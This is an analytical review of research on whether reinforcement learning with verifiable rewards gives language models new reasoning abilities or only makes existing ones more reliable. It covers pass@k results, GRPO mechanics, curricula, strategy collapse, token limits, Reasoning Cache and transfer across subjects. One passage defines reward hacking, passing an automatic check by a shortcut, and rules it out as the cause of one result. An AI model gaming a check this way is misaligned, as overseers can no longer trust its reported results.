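The best-known sceptical paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It covered several model families and training algorithms, and sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem (small k), but with many attempts the base models caught up or overtook them. Many problems were solvable only by the base model, and very few only by the trained one. Most of the improvement came from problems that the base model already solved sometimes, where training raised accuracy above 90%. The trained model also failed on problems where the base model's accuracy was zero.

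Yue and colleagues guarded against lucky guesses. Their programming tasks required code that passed every unit test, one of their mathematics benchmarks had answers too complex to guess easily, and they read a sample of the AIME traces by hand. They also tested distilled models, which learn from the worked solutions of a stronger model, and found that these stayed ahead of their base models even at large k. This shows that pass@k can detect new ability when training adds it, which makes it hard to blame the metric for their other results.

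They explain the result by contrasting language models with AlphaGo, which discovered an unconventional Go move through reinforcement learning. There are far more possible responses to a prompt than possible Go games. A model that explores by sampling one token at a time rarely strays from the responses its pretraining made likely, and it gets no reward until it has finished a correct solution.

Their remaining evidence is weaker. They found that the trained models' responses had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the base model gave the tokens high probability on average, and concluded that the base model could already produce those responses. But in a long text, a few decisive tokens that the base model would rarely choose barely change the average. For example, if the base model gives 995 tokens of a 1,000-token trace a probability of 90% each and the other five a probability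 of 1% each, the perplexity is 1.14, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 90%. Yet the chance that the base model makes all five unlikely choices is one in ten billion.

*AuXSpec* (2026) reports an exception to this pattern in a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. Reinforcement learning raised the model's pass@256 from 85.7% to 96.3%, and the trained model's pass@8 was higher than the starting model's pass@256. Thirty-three problems were solvable only after training, and one only before it. The gap between the two models narrowed from 128 to 256 attempts, partly because the trained model had few unsolved problems left, so the starting model might have closed more of the gap with further attempts.

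Yue and colleagues limit their claim to the RLVR methods then used in the open-source community, although they found the same pattern in Magistral Medium, a model close to the frontier in mid-2025. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question as debated and listed studies on both sides.

### Learning from problems with no successes

The most common RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has a specific weakness on problems that the model never solves. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain, the algorithm makes a group of attempts at each problem, gives attempt i a reward r_i of 1 or 0, and computes its advantage,

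A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by adapting Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured symbols on their tapes. The researchers invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a given pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct tried each of the 100 test puzzles 128 times and solved none. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts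 puts its average success rate below about 0.02%.

Ordinary GRPO made no progress, as expected. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a factory handled correctly. This helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 training steps, with almost no complete solutions. So they used partial credit only as a warm-up and then switched to rewarding complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly. The trained model eventually solved all the test puzzles.

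That change is hard to describe as more reliable use of an existing solution. It doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' findings about standard RLVR, because partial credit gave the model information that a reward for complete solutions could not. The 100% result shows that the model learned to do something its base version could not, but it doesn't show extrapolation beyond the new training data, because the training and test puzzles came from the same family. In separate transfer tests, models improved on harder and recombined versions of their training problems but remained weak on problems that needed a different method. OMEGA, which Sun also led, found a similar pattern.

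### Gains hidden behind losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that standard RLVR can add some abilities to a model while removing others, so a falling pass@256 does not show that training added nothing. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is within about 10^−15 of 1. More training on the problem can't noticeably raise that figure, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often and makes rarer ones less likely.

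They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the fifth epoch and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They also tracked 976 problems from three benchmarks, 265 of which the base model had failed on all 256 attempts. After two epochs, the model solved 70 of those 265 at least once. By the end, it solved only 38 of them and failed 152 problems that the base model had solved. Pass@256 shows only the net loss of 114 problems, not the separate gains and losses.

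Some of these changes are noise. If a problem's success rate stays the same, a single success is equally likely to occur before or after training, so one success after training doesn't show that the model improved. Five successes would all come after training only 3% of the time. Of the 38 problems gained, 21 rest on one correct attempt and only three on five or more, and with hundreds of problems in the test, chance could account for some of those three. Of the 152 lost, 32 had at least five correct attempts before training. The evidence that training destroyed some ability is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it created any.

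Chen and colleagues also tried updating the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. But a model with a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts still has an 87% chance of failing the first eight, so the model could probably already solve many of these problems given enough attempts. A refined version of the method kept pass@256 within half a point of the base model's on three benchmarks and raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025. That gain is three more problems out of 30, from a single training run. The method seems to do more to prevent losses than to add abilities.

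Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that shrinkage and expansion happen at different stages of training. They calculate how an average update changes the score that determines a token's probability. If π(v) is the current probability of token v and A(v) is its advantage, the change is proportional to

π(v) · [(1 − π(v))·A(v) − Σ π(u)·A(u)],

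where the sum runs over all other tokens u. Because of the factor π(v) at the front, a token that the model almost never chooses hardly changes, however good it is. Early training therefore strengthens good choices that the model already makes often. As those approach certainty, their updates shrink, and a rare but better choice can gain ground if the model happens to sample it.

On this account, longer training should eventually bring new abilities. Chen and colleagues instead found that newly solved problems appeared early and then dwindled. But their run lasted only 140 training steps, so it may have ended before a later stage began.

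### Longer solutions from more reliable steps

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) question whether new ability and greater reliability are separate. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on single operations in four invented systems of algebra, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. In one system, based on the Enigma cipher machine, each element is three letters. Combining "A,C,Z" with "B,B,C" gives "B,D,B", because each letter in the first element moves forward by the alphabet position of the matching letter in the second, counting A as zero and starting again after Z.

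Before training, the models failed all 128 attempts at some of the longer test expressions. After training on single operations alone, they solved 22.6% of those expressions at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%.

Wang and colleagues explain this with what they call the multiplicative barrier, the compounding-error baseline applied to training. A model with a 30% chance of getting each of five independent steps right solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. Raising the chance per step to 70% raises the total to 17%. In their tests, the product of the step accuracies correlated strongly with accuracy on the whole expression, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96.

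Whether the result is a genuinely new capability, as the paper describes it, depends on where one draws the line. With a success rate of 0.24%, a model has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000, so a test that allowed more attempts would have counted some of these problems as solvable from the start. But an ability that takes 1,000 attempts and a reliable answer-checker is of little use in most fields. For practical purposes, more reliable steps can produce real depth extrapolation.

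However, greater reliability at single steps can't make up for a missing step, because if the model has no chance of getting one step right, the product of the steps' success rates is zero. The Llama and Gemma models also got noticeably worse at some single-step operations they had already mastered.

### An experiment with a known training history

Zhang and colleagues controlled everything their models learned, which removed a major source of uncertainty in this dispute. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, these base models solved nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then trained copies with GRPO, each on about 200,000 problems from a different range of difficulty, and applied their step check to every result.

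On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, training on 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. It did so even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in either stage of that model's training. When the training problems had 7 to 10 or 17 to 20 operations, rewards soon stopped rising. The large gains came only from training near the edge of competence, where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

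This result explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, and found that reinforcement learning made models more reliable without giving them new ability. Studies that found new ability often used unfamiliar tasks on which the model could still earn some reward. The benefit also depended on how much hard material was in pretraining. Reinforcement learning helped most when about 20% of the pretraining problems came from the upper end of the range, adding more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. With more hard material than that, the base model was already better and had less to gain.

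Adding a stage of ordinary next-token training on problems near the edge of the model's ability, before reinforcement learning, also helped. With the same amount of computation, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

To test breadth transfer, the researchers pretrained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and a small share of school problems with only two. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on equal numbers of zoo and school problems at every level of difficulty. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the models failed to learn the harder school problems even when trained on them directly. When the share was 1%, the models learned even the school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

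In the paper's other experiments, transfer also depended on the difficulty of the school problems in pretraining and on the later training, so the 1% figure is not a general threshold. When the school problems in pretraining covered all levels of difficulty, 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer, even with no school problems in the reinforcement learning. When pretraining contained 1% two-operation school problems, the later training still needed about 10% school problems to produce much transfer.

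We should not expect these numbers to hold for large models. The models in the experiment had a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens and learned only arithmetic in a few settings. One per cent of their pretraining data was about 100 million tokens, roughly the length of a thousand books, and few specialised subjects make up as much as one per cent of a general model's data. But a general model can draw on related subjects, which these small models could not.

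The broader pattern has more support. The Manufactoria model had 4 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues found new multi-step solutions in models of up to 12 billion. In both cases, training helped on problems the base model had failed, once the model could already do something well enough to earn a reward. It is reasonable to expect the same of larger models, but an outsider can't tell from the training data which problems are at the limit of a large model's ability. Finding that limit requires giving the model many attempts at problems of increasing difficulty and checking the steps in its correct answers.

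### Whether easy-to-hard training helps

If models learn most at the edge of their competence, it seems natural to start training with easy problems and move to harder ones as the models improve. Two 2026 papers reach opposite conclusions about such curricula, but they test different things.

Cai and colleagues report that combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. They tested five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they measured how many attempts the model needed for each problem and chose 20 problems that it solved very rarely or not at all. They fine-tuned it on a stronger model's worked solutions to these, then ran GRPO on problems whose difficulty suited its current ability.

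Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, tested whether the order of training problems affects how well models solve harder ones. They gave six models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters the same amount of training on arithmetic and logic puzzles, either in random order or from easy to hard. The order made no consistent difference with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For example, they trained Llama 3.2 1B on arithmetic problems with one to five steps. Its accuracy on ten-step problems rose from 5% to 60% with random order and to 63% with easy-to-hard order.

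| | Cai and colleagues | Mordig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Choice of problems, plus a stronger model's solutions | Order of the same problems |
| Measure of difficulty | Attempts the model needed | Structure of the problem |
| Main measure of success | pass@1 and pass@256 | Accuracy on harder problems |
| Result | 9.8 points higher pass@256 than the base models | No consistent benefit |

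The gain that Cai and colleagues report cannot be credited to the curriculum alone, because the worked solutions are a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to add new abilities. Some of the base scores are also suspiciously low. A DeepSeek model built for mathematical reasoning solved only 15.2% of one benchmark's problems on a single attempt and none of the AIME 2024 problems. The token limit may have cut its answers short, or the checker may have rejected their format. If so, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish and present an answer.

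Mordig and colleagues provide better evidence about ordering, though only for medium-sized models and synthetic puzzles. Random order may have worked as well because their training sets spanned several difficulty levels, so most batches would have included some problems near the limit of the model's ability. If a model fails every problem in its training set, reordering them cannot help because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. The model first needs partial credit, worked solutions or easier problems.

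## Finding why reasoning fails on harder problems and what longer thinking changes

A model that fails on harder problems may have used a bad method, made mistakes carrying out a good one, or run out of tokens. Each failure needs a different remedy, but the final answer looks equally wrong in all three cases, so researchers have to read the reasoning traces to tell them apart.

### Sorting traces by strategy

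Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, built a task that makes the model's choice of method easy to see. The model gets the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and must find several different inputs that produce that output. One function adds the first and last digits and keeps the remainder after division by 5. It then replaces each digit in between with its own remainder and drops the last digit.

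Suppose the output is 424331344. The model can work backwards by copying the last eight digits into the middle of the input and choosing a first and last digit whose sum leaves a remainder of 4, such as 4 and 0, which gives 4243313440. Pang and Wang call this strategy derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess a complete input, run the function on it and guess again if it fails. Enumeration is very unlikely to succeed here because only about one ten-digit string in two million works.

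Pang and Wang wrote 24 functions for which several inputs can give the same output. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR on 18 of them and kept 6 for testing. In training, the model had to find two inputs that produce a given output of four to six digits. The basic test used the same settings with the 6 held-out functions, and four other tests were harder. One required three to six inputs, one used outputs of six to ten digits, and one did both. The fourth, Length Change, used new functions whose output is one digit longer or shorter than the input, whereas inputs and outputs in training always had the same length.

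Before looking at accuracy, the researchers had a second model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, label each trace as derivation, enumeration or a repetitive loop, and they counted loops as enumeration. The model's labels matched their own on 96 of 100 traces. The researchers included both correct and incorrect traces, avoiding a weakness of OMEGA's matrix analysis, which counted only wrong answers.

On the basic test, 85% of the traces used derivation and accuracy was about 90%. On the three harder tests, which changed the length of the output or its relation to the input, derivation fell below 50%. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model only had to find more inputs, but fell to 6% on Length Change. Most failures were loops in which the model kept trying digits until it reached its limit of 8,192 tokens. Pang and Wang call this reasoning-strategy collapse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*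 (2026) instead uses "strategy collapse" to mean the loss of distinct strategies during training.

Pang and Wang argue that neither a weak base model nor reward hacking explains the collapse. Reward hacking means passing the automatic check through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The trained model solved about 90% of problems with unfamiliar functions, mostly by a valid method, so it could do the task and had learned a real way of doing it.

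That argument is sound, but it doesn't show that derivation would have worked on the harder problems. The model used derivation in 48% of its Length Change traces and scored 6% overall. Even if every point came from those traces, they would have averaged only 12.5%. So the model was bad at derivation on these problems, and it also used it less often. Length Change problems also differ from the training problems in more than length. All six functions use remainders after division by 5, which don't appear in the descriptions of the training functions, and the sample problem above has a nine-digit output and requires three inputs.

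### Why problems with one answer helped

The remedy was to use training problems with only one correct input for half of the training set. In a typical problem of this kind, the function reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. After this mixed training, derivation on Length Change rose from 48% to 92%, and accuracy from 6% to 25%. Two repeat runs gave similar results. Accuracy on the basic test hardly changed.

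This was unexpected, because the added problems are not clearly harder than the originals and are less like the tests, which require several answers. Pang and Wang attribute the result to how well the reward separates guessing from working backwards. If only one six-digit string in a million is correct, a model that guesses almost never earns a reward, while one that works backwards often does. When many inputs are correct, guessing succeeds more often, so training sometimes reinforces it.

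They express this in terms of p_t, the model's chance of eventually reaching a correct answer after it has written t tokens. If the only reward comes at the end, the credit due to the next token is

A_t = p_(t+1) − p_t.

Working out one digit of the input raises p a lot, while ruling out one of a million possible guesses barely changes it. GRPO gives every token in a trace the same credit, but Pang and Wang prove that with large groups of attempts, its average update points in the same direction as one that credits each step by how much it changes p. This holds for any task with a reward at the end, so it explains how training can favour derivation without checking the steps. It does not predict whether the model will still derive answers on new problems.

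Pang and Wang tried cutting the token limit from about 8,000 to 5,000 and banning certain digits in the answer, which should also make guessing less rewarding. Both changes increased derivation on the harder tests. Adding more functions with several correct inputs did not have the same effect as the one-answer problems, so greater variety is unlikely to explain their effect.

But choosing the right strategy solved only part of the problem. With mixed training, the model used derivation on Length Change even more often than the first model had on the basic test, yet it recovered less than a quarter of the lost accuracy. When Pang and Wang raised the share of one-answer problems to three quarters, derivation became still more common but accuracy fell. On 128 problems where models trained with different mixtures disagreed, the three-quarters model made execution mistakes on 33%, compared with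 24% for the model trained on equal shares. In one trace, the model worked out the first few digits correctly, wrote that it would solve for the rest "similarly" and then gave two wrong answers.

Pang and Wang also trained a simple classifier to predict the choice of strategy from a model's internal values. For the model that collapsed, the classifier did better than chance even before the model had written any reasoning. They suggest that this model may select its strategy before it starts reasoning, regardless of the problem. But by then the model has read the whole prompt. Their baseline already accounts for which function and test each problem came from, so the classifier must have used something else, possibly the output string or the number of answers required. The model may well have been reacting to the problem.

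The main results come from one base model, which Pang and Wang chose because it showed the effect. They set aside Llama-3.1-8B, which reached only 27% on the basic test after training, and Qwen3-4B, which reached 98% after just 20 training steps. A stronger model may not collapse in the same way. The procedure is easier to apply elsewhere, although traces in real subjects often mix several strategies, and the researcher has to choose the categories before sorting the traces.

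### Why a token limit teaches models to stop early

Many of the failed traces ended at the token limit, but raising the limit may not fix them, because a model trained under a fixed token budget often cannot use a larger one.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which is the average reward over traces no longer than H_train. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, a trace that would have reached the right answer at 20,000 gets no reward, while a correct trace of 10,000 tokens gets the full reward. The model therefore learns to stop early, even on problems that need longer traces. Qwen3-4B-Instruct can take in about 262,000 tokens, but it finishes 99% of its answers to one mathematics competition within 16,000. Its developers have not published the training limit, but Wu and colleagues infer from this pattern that it was about 16,000.

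When a model continues past its training limit, it has to choose each token after more of its own text than it ever produced in training, and it often becomes wordy or repeats itself.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, show that length can cause this decline even when the problems get no harder. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 64 unrelated three-digit by two-digit multiplications in one prompt. Accuracy fell steadily to below 5% on the last few. No multiplication depends on an earlier one, so accumulated errors can't be the cause. In a related run, the model reached the last seven problems in 53% of its first attempts and got only 7% of those answers right. When the researchers cut the reasoning trace every 2,048 tokens and kept only the last 256, accuracy over all 64 problems rose from 47% to 74%. On logic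 puzzles, a larger model often wrote that it was giving up and then started repeating itself.

Extra thinking can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut reasoning traces off after each step and made the model answer at that point. On questions about images and diagrams, stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average compared with the full traces. That overstates the loss, because checking after every step gives the model many chances at a lucky guess. But luck probably doesn't explain all of it, since models abandoned a correct answer more often on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. DeepSeek-R1's rejection of correct answers on easy OMEGA problems fits the same pattern.

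### How Reasoning Cache works

Reasoning Cache, the method that Wu and colleagues developed, gives a model more thinking time without ever making it write one very long trace. Each round has four steps:

1. **Reason.** The model reads the problem and the current summary, which is empty at first, and writes a trace of up to 16,000 tokens.
2. **Summarise.** It reads the problem, the new trace and the old summary, and writes a new summary of one or two paragraphs.
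3. **Discard.** The program deletes the trace.
4. **Continue.** The model starts a new trace from the problem and the new summary.

The last trace gives the final answer. With T rounds and a limit of H_R tokens per trace, the total budget is about T × H_R, so 32 rounds of 16,000 tokens come to 512,000 tokens. The model never works from a text much longer than those it was trained on. In most rounds it checks the result in the summary, and in others it tries a different approach or repeats the old one.

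This helps even without special training. Wu and colleagues then trained the model to make better use of its summaries. They ran three rounds on each problem, picked two of the summaries and had the model write eight new traces from each. They used GRPO to reward the traces that reached the correct answer. In a second stage, they stored the summaries and used them as starting points, so the model could practise late rounds without regenerating the earlier ones.

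The table gives accuracy on the November 2025 HMMT, a mathematics competition, and on FrontierScience, a set of expert-written problems in physics, chemistry and biology. The Reasoning Cache rows give results with 192,000 tokens for HMMT and 256,000 for FrontierScience.

| Model and method | HMMT | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 16,000 tokens | 39.8% | 23.3% |
| Base model with Reasoning Cache | 56.7% | 29.5% |
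| Ordinary reinforcement learning, then Reasoning Cache | 60.2% | 33.5% |
| Reasoning Cache in both training and testing | 66.3% | 34.1% |

With 512,000 tokens, the last of these models reached nearly 70% on HMMT, about 30 points above the base model. About 17 of those points came from the procedure alone, about 10 from training, and the rest from raising the budget from 192,000 to 512,000 tokens.

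The FrontierScience score rose from 23.3% to 34.1%, even though the added training used only mathematics. Wu and colleagues credit their training method with teaching a skill that works across subjects. But the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning came within 0.6 points of theirs when it also used Reasoning Cache, and more than half of the gain needed no added training. These results are good evidence that summarising and continuing helps outside mathematics, but much weaker evidence that the special training does. They also provide little evidence about unfamiliar subjects, since the base model very probably saw plenty of science in pretraining.

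Wu and colleagues tested whether longer thinking lets a model solve new problems, using problems that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts. With Reasoning Cache and 256,000 tokens per attempt, the base model's pass@16 on these problems was 20%, and the trained model's was nearly 35%. Sixteen attempts of that length use about as many tokens as 256 attempts of 16,000, so the gain probably comes from how the model used the tokens rather than how many it used. Zero successes in 256 attempts is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.2%, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems occasionally. This doesn't affect the 15-point gap between the two models, because both had the same problems and token budget.

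### Where summaries fail

A summary can pass on mistakes as well as progress. Cao and Xie ran Reasoning Cache on Futoshiki, a puzzle about placing numbers in a grid, and found that a false conclusion that the puzzle had no solution could remain in the summary and reappear in later rounds. Stopping at the first complete answer would have given 49.9% accuracy, compared with about 41% when the model used its full limit of 128,000 tokens. On mathematics problems, continuing gave higher accuracy, at 52.2% compared with 42.9% for stopping at the first answer. The stopping rule therefore has to be chosen by testing on the kind of problem at hand.

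The length of each round matters too. On the 64 multiplications, Reasoning Cache reached only 28% accuracy on the last seven problems after eight rounds, even though Cao and Xie gave it a perfect record of its earlier answers. The small model was failing well before the end of each 16,000-token trace. With a summary every 2,048 tokens, its accuracy on those seven problems was 80%. But rounds can be too short. When Wu and colleagues cut the trace limit for their larger model to 4,000 tokens, nearly half of the traces ended unfinished, the summaries recorded little progress, and accuracy dropped.

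Wu and colleagues expect little benefit from the method on problems that require a long search, where a short summary can't list everything the model has tried. It also works less well with models that follow instructions poorly. Because the training rewards each trace only for its own answer, the model has no reason to use a round to explore an idea that might help later.

The most important limit for new fields is that this training needs answers a program can check. Two later papers loosen that requirement. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs, with a second model grading each proof from 0 to 7 against a detailed marking scheme. The model improved more over repeated rounds than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. However, someone still has to produce a sound marking scheme for every training problem,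 which may be difficult where experts disagree.

Cao and Xie train a separate model to write the summaries, without using answers. They reward a summary when the reasoning model predicts nearly the same next tokens after reading it as after reading the full trace. With 32,000 tokens, this raised accuracy on 220 mathematics problems from 40.4% to 46.5%, slightly above the 45.9% that the base model reached with Reasoning Cache. With 128,000 tokens, Reasoning Cache scored about 4 points higher. This training could work in a field without an answer key, but the developer would still need known answers to check whether it had helped.

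### Plotting accuracy against the budget

This makes a score at a single token budget hard to interpret. When Wu and colleagues' base model writes one continuous trace, it almost always stops within 16,000 tokens, so raising the limit further would leave its HMMT score at about 40%, but the same model reaches 57% with summaries. A useful report therefore plots accuracy against the token budget, shows where the curve flattens and states how the model used the extra tokens.

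McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, offer a definition of flattening. If y(B) is the percentage score at the largest budget tested, B, they compute

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

which is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call the remaining growth weak when g is below 1, which means that the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points.

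In one set of tests, leading models from 2025 and early 2026 could submit answers repeatedly, and earlier text was summarised when it grew too long. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. The gains varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early while later models generally kept improving, so a comparison at a small budget would have hidden part of the progress. Scores on tests of hacking ability also kept rising with larger budgets, which matters for judging the risk of misuse.

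With few problems, though, the 1-point threshold is too fine. McFadyen and colleagues used 12 FrontierMath problems and made five attempts at each under each condition. One extra success during the last doubling raises the score by 1.7 points and g by about 5.5, so a curve can count as flat only if the last doubling brought no new successes. With so few attempts, that could easily happen by chance. The plot should show the number of problems and the margin of error.

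Their curves also count a problem as solved once any submission is correct, and a model could submit up to 999 times. The curves can therefore never fall, and like pass@k they give credit for right answers that the model later abandons. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the models learned whether each submission was correct, but 8.3 when they did not. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered scores on most of the benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

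Someone who plans to use a model without an answer key should therefore also plot the accuracy of the final answer, which is what a user would receive. That accuracy can fall as the budget grows, and the best budget is where it peaks.

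## Testing new subjects and models whose training data is hidden

Harder problems and larger token budgets mostly test a model within one subject. Deployers often need breadth transfer, the ability to work in a subject that the last stage of training left out. Researchers can measure this directly when developers publish their training data.

### Open models with published training data

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models before and after RLVR. They knew which subjects each model's RLVR data covered, so they could sort 16 benchmarks into those inside and outside its training subjects. The benchmarks covered mathematics, programming, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, pass@1 rose by 2.87 points inside the training subjects and fell by 3.19 points outside them.

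Results varied widely around these averages. Three models lost between 23 and 28 points each outside their training subjects, and without those three the average change is a gain of 1.3 points. Twelve of the 18 models did worse outside their training subjects, but the median change across all 18 was only −2.5 points. Eight of the 18 did worse even inside their training subjects, so they had no gain to transfer.

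The 18 models also differed in their training methods, and many had trained on a mixture of subjects. To remove those differences, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on programming, and one on "knowledge-intensive" questions from other subjects. No copy improved significantly overall outside its own area, but the mathematics copy got better at programming.

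Hu and colleagues conclude that gains from training transfer to subjects that require similarly structured reasoning. Mathematics and programming proceed by exact steps, whereas a legal or medical question may require interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence. Among the 18 models, those trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on programming, but lost 0.3 on the knowledge-intensive benchmarks.

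This account does not easily explain why the copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge-intensive questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning contains structured reasoning, which would explain the gain but not the loss. Training with a limit of 8,192 tokens may also have led the copy to finish its answers, which would help most in mathematics, where traces tend to be long.

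The choice of base model mattered too. When Hu and colleagues gave the mathematics training to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, a small but statistically significant gain. The evidence therefore supports little transfer better than none. It also concerns only the RLVR stage, since the pretraining data for all of these models included some law and medicine.

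### The same problem in another form

Subjects differ in both facts and reasoning, so either difference could cause a model's failure to transfer between them. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) removed the difference in facts by giving models the same planning problem in three forms.

Suppose making a salad means boiling eggs for 10 minutes, chopping vegetables for 5 and then mixing everything for 2. With enough helpers, the shortest time is 12 minutes, because the chopping can happen while the eggs boil. In the text version, the model reads a description like this one. In the graph version, it gets a list of which steps come before others, with their durations, and must find the longest path from start to end. In the code version, it gets a Python function that finds the longest path and must work out what the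 function returns. All three versions have the same answer and can be solved with the same method.

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on one of three forms (graphs, code or text) and tested them on all three. Models trained on graphs or code scored high on that form but did not reliably improve on text. Llama and Olmo models behaved similarly.

A mixture worked better. The table shows how accurately the 1.5-billion-parameter model, after 80 training steps, solved 225 text problems and the same kind of problem written in African American Vernacular English. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, was not trained on the task.

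| Training | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps on graphs, then 40 on text | 78.2% | 57.3% |
| 80 steps on text | 69.8% | 50.7% |
| 40 steps on text, then 40 on graphs | 43.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 72.4% |

Training on graphs clearly helped the model with text, but only after it had also trained on text. The order matters a lot, probably because a model trained on graphs last loses some of what it learned from text.

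The last column shows the risk of choosing a model by its benchmark score. The small model matches GPT-4o on standard English but trails it by 15 points on the dialect, even though the planning problem is no harder.

The benefit of starting with a symbolic form also varied by subject. After training on mathematics problems, a model that had started with code scored 23% on physics, compared with 13.5% for one that had trained on text alone. When the training subject was physics, starting with code made almost no difference to either score.

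### Combining skills in a task the model never practised

Sun and colleagues found that models trained on two skills separately rarely learned to combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that this was because the training had never rewarded combining skills.

Researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B 25 string-transforming functions with meaningless names such as func_16. One deletes repeated letters, for instance, and another puts brackets around every letter. They then hid the definitions and used GRPO to train the model on problems that apply two functions in a row. The training problems used only some of the functions, and the test used the others.

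Accuracy on three functions in a row rose from 5% to about 30%, and on four in a row from 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised more than two. The trained model's lead over the starting model also grew with more attempts. On five functions, the lead was about 4 points with one attempt and about 25 points with 1,024. Yue and colleagues reported the opposite pattern. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the growing lead because the answer is a whole string.

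Training on single functions did not have this effect. It raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%. If errors were independent, accuracy on pairs should then be 81%, but it stayed below 25%, and accuracy on longer combinations was near zero. In most of its failures on three-function problems, the model ignored all but one function or misread how the functions fitted together. After training on pairs, most of the remaining errors were mistakes within a single function.

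This seems to conflict with the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where training on single operations was enough to produce longer solutions. The models' earlier training may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues had first fine-tuned their model on traces that each dealt with one function, which may have taught it to stop after one.

To test transfer to another task, they used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one answer is 3 × 5 + 7. None of the models had been trained on Countdown with reinforcement learning, but some had learned its basic skills through fine-tuning.

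| Basic Countdown skills | Reinforcement learning on strings | Accuracy with three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | about 17% |
| Yes | Single functions | about 20% |
| Yes | Single functions and pairs | 35% |
| No | Single functions and pairs | complete failure |

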